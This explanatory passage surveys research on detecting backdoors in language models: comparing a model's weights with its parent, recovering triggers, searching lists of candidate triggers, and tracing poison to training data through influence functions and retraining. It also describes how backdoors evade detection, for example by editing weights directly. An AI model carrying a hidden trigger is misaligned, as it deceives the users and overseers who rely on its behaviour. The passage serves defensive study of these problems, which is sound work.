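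Zhong and Raghunathan tested nine kinds of backdoored model. For eight of them, the method flagged between 93% and 100% of responses to triggered prompts, and fewer than 1% of ordinary conversations. For the ninth, the results table shows that it flagged only 67% of triggered responses, although the paper's text gives the 93% to 100% range for all nine. The ninth model's triggers included "2024" and "OpenAI", which are common in ordinary conversations, so the recorded ranges probably covered them. The method did much better on a similar model with more unusual triggers.

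The method flags suspicious inputs, not suspicious models, so it can't reveal a trigger that never appears in the inputs it checks. A company whose model has an unknown backdoor could run its customer-service logs through the method and read the flagged messages. At a false-alarm rate of 0.26%, 10,000 harmless messages would produce about 26 false alarms.

An investigator who has one triggered message could compare each model in a chain with its parent and look for the step where the message first stands out. This wouldn't depend on later models inheriting the backdoor, but a chain of seven models could need six comparisons. Comparing model 4 with model 1 would cover three steps and allow a binary search, but the backdoor might be harder to see among the other changes. Zhong and Raghunathan compared models only with their immediate predecessors, so it isn't clear how well comparisons across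 several steps would work.

The method also needs the parent's weights. With them, it flagged at least 98.7% of triggered prompts on five models that attackers could unlock with a secret phrase. When Zhong and Raghunathan analysed the child's weights without subtracting the parent's, it still flagged every triggered prompt for two of the models. For the other three it flagged 6%, 7% and 41%, along with about 10% of ordinary conversations, so for two of these three it flagged triggered prompts less often than harmless ones.

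Ogawa and colleagues give this dependence as one reason to reconstruct the history of models. Errors in that history can spoil detection. If the real parent is missing and the investigator subtracts the grandparent's weights instead, the difference covers two training steps, and the backdoor could have entered at either. If the investigator mistakes a sibling for the parent, a backdoor that both models inherited will largely cancel out. Detection can also help reconstruct the history, since two models that respond to the same strange phrase are probably related.

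A large change in the weights is not suspicious by itself. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* compared a backdoored fine-tune and a harmless one with their common parent. The study used the same fine-tuning method for both, and its detection rule flagged both. The most unusual change scored 14.6 in the backdoored model and 14.1 in the harmless one.

### When the parent is unavailable

An investigator without the parent's weights may be able to build a substitute. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) take a public model that they assume is clean and train it to reproduce the suspect's internal activity on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. The public model can come from a different family. Because the prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, the substitute learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not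 the backdoor. The investigator then looks for prompts on which the two models still differ.

Haselhorst and colleagues ranked 518 groups of prompts by the size of this difference. They scored the top ten on a scale where 1 means that the groups most relevant to the backdoor come first. The ranking scored 0.74 for a backdoor triggered by obsessive praise of Harry Potter and 0.34 for a well-known one triggered by an arbitrary code word. A random order would score about 0.01. But the researchers had deliberately included some groups close to the triggers, arguing that any large collection of prompts would contain similar ones. That assumption seems reasonable for Harry Potter but less so for an odd phrase about refunds.

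The output is also only a ranking of prompts, and even a clean model will have a prompt at the top. Someone still has to read the top prompts and decide whether they point to a backdoor.

### Recovering an unknown trigger

Microsoft's scanner, which the company described in February 2026, tries to recover the trigger from the suspect model alone. It uses the fact that language models memorise some of their training data, and that backdoored models seem to memorise the poisoned examples especially well. The scanner works as follows:

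1. Prompt the model with only the special markers that normally structure a conversation. With no question to answer, the model may reproduce fragments of its training data.
2. Pick out pieces of text that stand out in these fragments.
3. Add each piece to ordinary prompts and measure how the model reacts. A trigger tends to draw the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and make its response much more predictable.
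4. Rank the pieces by how closely they match the signs of a trigger.

The scanner requires the model's weights, but not its parent model, further training or knowledge of what the backdoor does. Microsoft tested it on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), it detected 36 of 41 poisoned models and flagged none of 13 clean ones. Thirteen clean models are too few to show that false alarms are rare, since a scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of 13.

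The scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response. A backdoor that makes a model write insecure code produces a different response each time, and the scanner recovered a working trigger for most but not all of six such models. The scanner also depends on the model having memorised the poisoned examples. When Haselhorst and colleagues looked for leaked training data in one of their own backdoored models, only one of 512 outputs contained any hint of the backdoor.

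If an attacker edits the weights directly, the model has no poisoned examples to memorise. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* reports a similar leak test on two models. The malicious response appeared in 31 of 39 outputs from the model trained on poisoned data, but the trigger appeared in none. Neither appeared in the outputs of the model with edited weights.

Another approach is to try a long list of possible triggers. Hughes and colleagues added each of about 24,000 tokens to about 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often they caused the misbehaviour. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 cases, but the researchers had put it on the list themselves, so this shows only that they could recognise the trigger once they had tried it. Three methods that searched without such a list never found the real trigger. They found strings that made the model misbehave for other reasons,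 as many strings can. In one model that classified messages as safe or unsafe, 97% of random tokens changed the answer.

Testing a list like this takes about 3.6 million responses per model, compared with 84 when the trigger is known. Testing three models instead of all six ancestors would save nearly 11 million responses, so a halving search is much more valuable here. The number of responses needed rises steeply for longer triggers, because 24,000 tokens can form 576 million two-token phrases.

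Some malicious behaviour has no trigger phrase. *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) studied models that insert an attacker's chosen content whenever they perform a particular task, such as writing a short poem. Its method compares a fine-tuned model with its parent on 141 tasks and selects the three on which the models' probabilities differ most. It then looks for words or phrases that appear in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's responses and in none of the parent's. The method identified the right task for 56 of 108 poisoned models, including 45 of the 53 in which the attack worked at least 60% of the time.

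### When a detector repeats its mistakes

Repeating a test helps only if its errors vary between runs. Sun and colleagues ran their detector three times on each of 30 clean models, with different random choices in each run. All three runs flagged the same single model. That model had learned to use the phrase "make sure" when summarising conversations. Its parent did not use the phrase, so more runs would probably have given the same result.

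Repeating each test and taking the majority result helps only when the errors are independent. Suppose a detector classifies 90% of models correctly but always returns the same result for the same model. A search that needs three tests would have a 73% chance of success, however often the investigator repeated them.

Related models can also share the feature that causes a false alarm. For example, all seven models in the chain might be clean, but the developer of model 5 might have trained it on summaries full of the phrase "make sure". Models 6 and 7 would inherit the tendency to use it, and the detector would flag all three. An investigator who starts from model 7 would find that model 4 passes and model 5 fails, and would conclude that model 5 introduced a backdoor. Testing the other models would appear to confirm this, because an inherited false alarm produces the same pattern as an inherited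 backdoor.

The best protection is to examine what the detector found. Sun and colleagues' method reports the suspicious words, so a person can see that "make sure" is harmless. A second detector can also help if it looks for something different. A clean model fine-tuned on the same task can help too, since it should show whether the task itself causes the alarm.

Some detectors make systematic errors on a whole type of model. The scanner BAIT looks for a first word after which a model always produces the same text, whatever the prompt. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) reports that, on models that write code, BAIT misses backdoors and raises false alarms because code has a rigid structure. Testing more code-writing models from the same family would not reveal the problem.

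False alarms add up over a long search, and they can also add up within a single model when it is checked for many tasks. Sun and colleagues had no false alarms in 430 checks of individual tasks on clean models. But when they checked all 141 tasks on every model, they flagged 21 of the 30 clean models. An error rate of less than 1% per task would be enough to produce that many false alarms.

A detector can also avoid false alarms without ever identifying a clean model as clean. The scanner in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* works without the trigger and can classify a model as backdoored, suspicious or clean. It classified four of five backdoored models as backdoored, and the fifth as suspicious, along with all 17 clean models. The researchers had also used these models to refine the scanner's rules, so it might do worse on new ones. In a search, a "backdoored" result would narrow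 the candidates to that model and its ancestors, but a "suspicious" result wouldn't rule any out.

The same paper warns that identifying where a model came from does not show that it behaves well. If the parcel company proved that its downloaded model was a merge of Alder and Birch, it would know which models to test next, but not whether they were safe.

### From the model to its training data

If the backdoor entered when somebody trained model 3, the next step is to find the training examples responsible. When the developer has kept the data and the trigger is known, a text search for the trigger phrase is the obvious place to start. The search takes little compute even for large datasets, but it can miss examples that use different wording. The exact phrase "Joe Biden" activated Hughes and colleagues' backdoor even though it never appeared in the training data. A text search would also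 miss a trait that passed through apparently unrelated data.

Other methods look for poisoned examples without knowing the trigger. *SCR* (2026) describes one for image classifiers. It uses trusted clean images to predict how the model should represent each training image, then looks for groups of images that differ from the prediction in the same way. Across twelve attacks on three sets of images, the method found more than 99.5% of the poisoned images on average and wrongly flagged fewer than 2% of the clean ones. In a dataset of 50,000 images with 500 poisoned, that could mean about 500 correct flags and nearly 1,000 false ones. The false flags matter little if the goal is to clean the data and retrain the model, but they are a bigger problem when trying to find out who supplied the poison. The results don't carry over directly to language models, whose training examples usually don't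 fall into fixed classes.

For language models, researchers have tried to estimate how much each training example contributed to a particular response. The best-known approach uses *influence functions*, which estimate what would have happened if the developer had left out one example. Let L(*q*) measure how unlikely the model finds the response *q*, and L(*z*) how unlikely it finds the training example *z*. With *n* training examples, removing *z* changes L(*q*) by about

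(1/*n*) ∇L(*q*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(*z*)

Here ∇ shows how each measure changes with the model's weights, and H describes how the training error curves around the final weights. A high score means the response would have been less likely without that example.

The exact calculation is impossible for a large model because H has a row and a column for every weight, which comes to 49 billion billion entries for a model with 7 billion weights. In 2023 Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic used an approximation to apply influence functions to models with up to 52 billion parameters. An investigator still has to calculate ∇L(*z*) for every example they are considering, which takes about as much work as training on all of them once. Accuracy is also doubtful. In 2024 Zhe Li and colleagues found that influence functions performed poorly on large language models in most of their tests.

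Even perfectly calculated scores could mislead when many examples teach the same behaviour. Sun and colleagues planted up to 50 poisoned examples among 1,000 harmless ones. Removing one of the 50 would leave 49 to teach the same behaviour, so each might seem unimportant. A safer approach is to use the scores to pick out a suspicious group, then retrain the model without it and check whether the backdoor disappears. If it does, the group was necessary, but removing harmless data can also stop a backdoor that depends on both harmless and poisoned data.

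The amount of training data on a subject is a poor guide to its effect on the model. Zhong and Raghunathan checked samples of the public data used to fine-tune OLMo, an open language model. Between 1.7% and 3.7% of the examples were about politics, but none of the main changes in the weights seemed related to politics. Prompts for the image generator Midjourney made up about 0.1% of the data, yet three of the main changes were related to them.

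Retraining can also identify the responsible dataset. For the model that Rahman and colleagues linked to 116 datasets, seven training runs would be enough if one dataset could produce the backdoor on its own. Each run would use half of the remaining datasets, and the result would show which half to divide next. The cost depends on the model's size, and a poisoned dataset might have a weaker effect when combined with fewer others.

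Testing saved copies from the original training run takes less work. If the developer saved 100 copies at regular intervals, a binary search could find the first one with the backdoor in seven tests. That copy would point to the data used just before it was saved. This works best if the developer used the datasets one after another. If the developer shuffled them together, the poisoned examples would be spread throughout the run, and the first copy with the backdoor would show only when the model had seen enough of them.

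None of these methods works for outsiders if the developer withholds the data. Hughes and colleagues point out that an attacker might also have deleted the poisoned examples. An investigator may still recover fragments that the model memorised, but otherwise the search stops at the training step. A developer who can't release the data could search it for the trigger phrase and publish the result, but outsiders would have to trust the answer.
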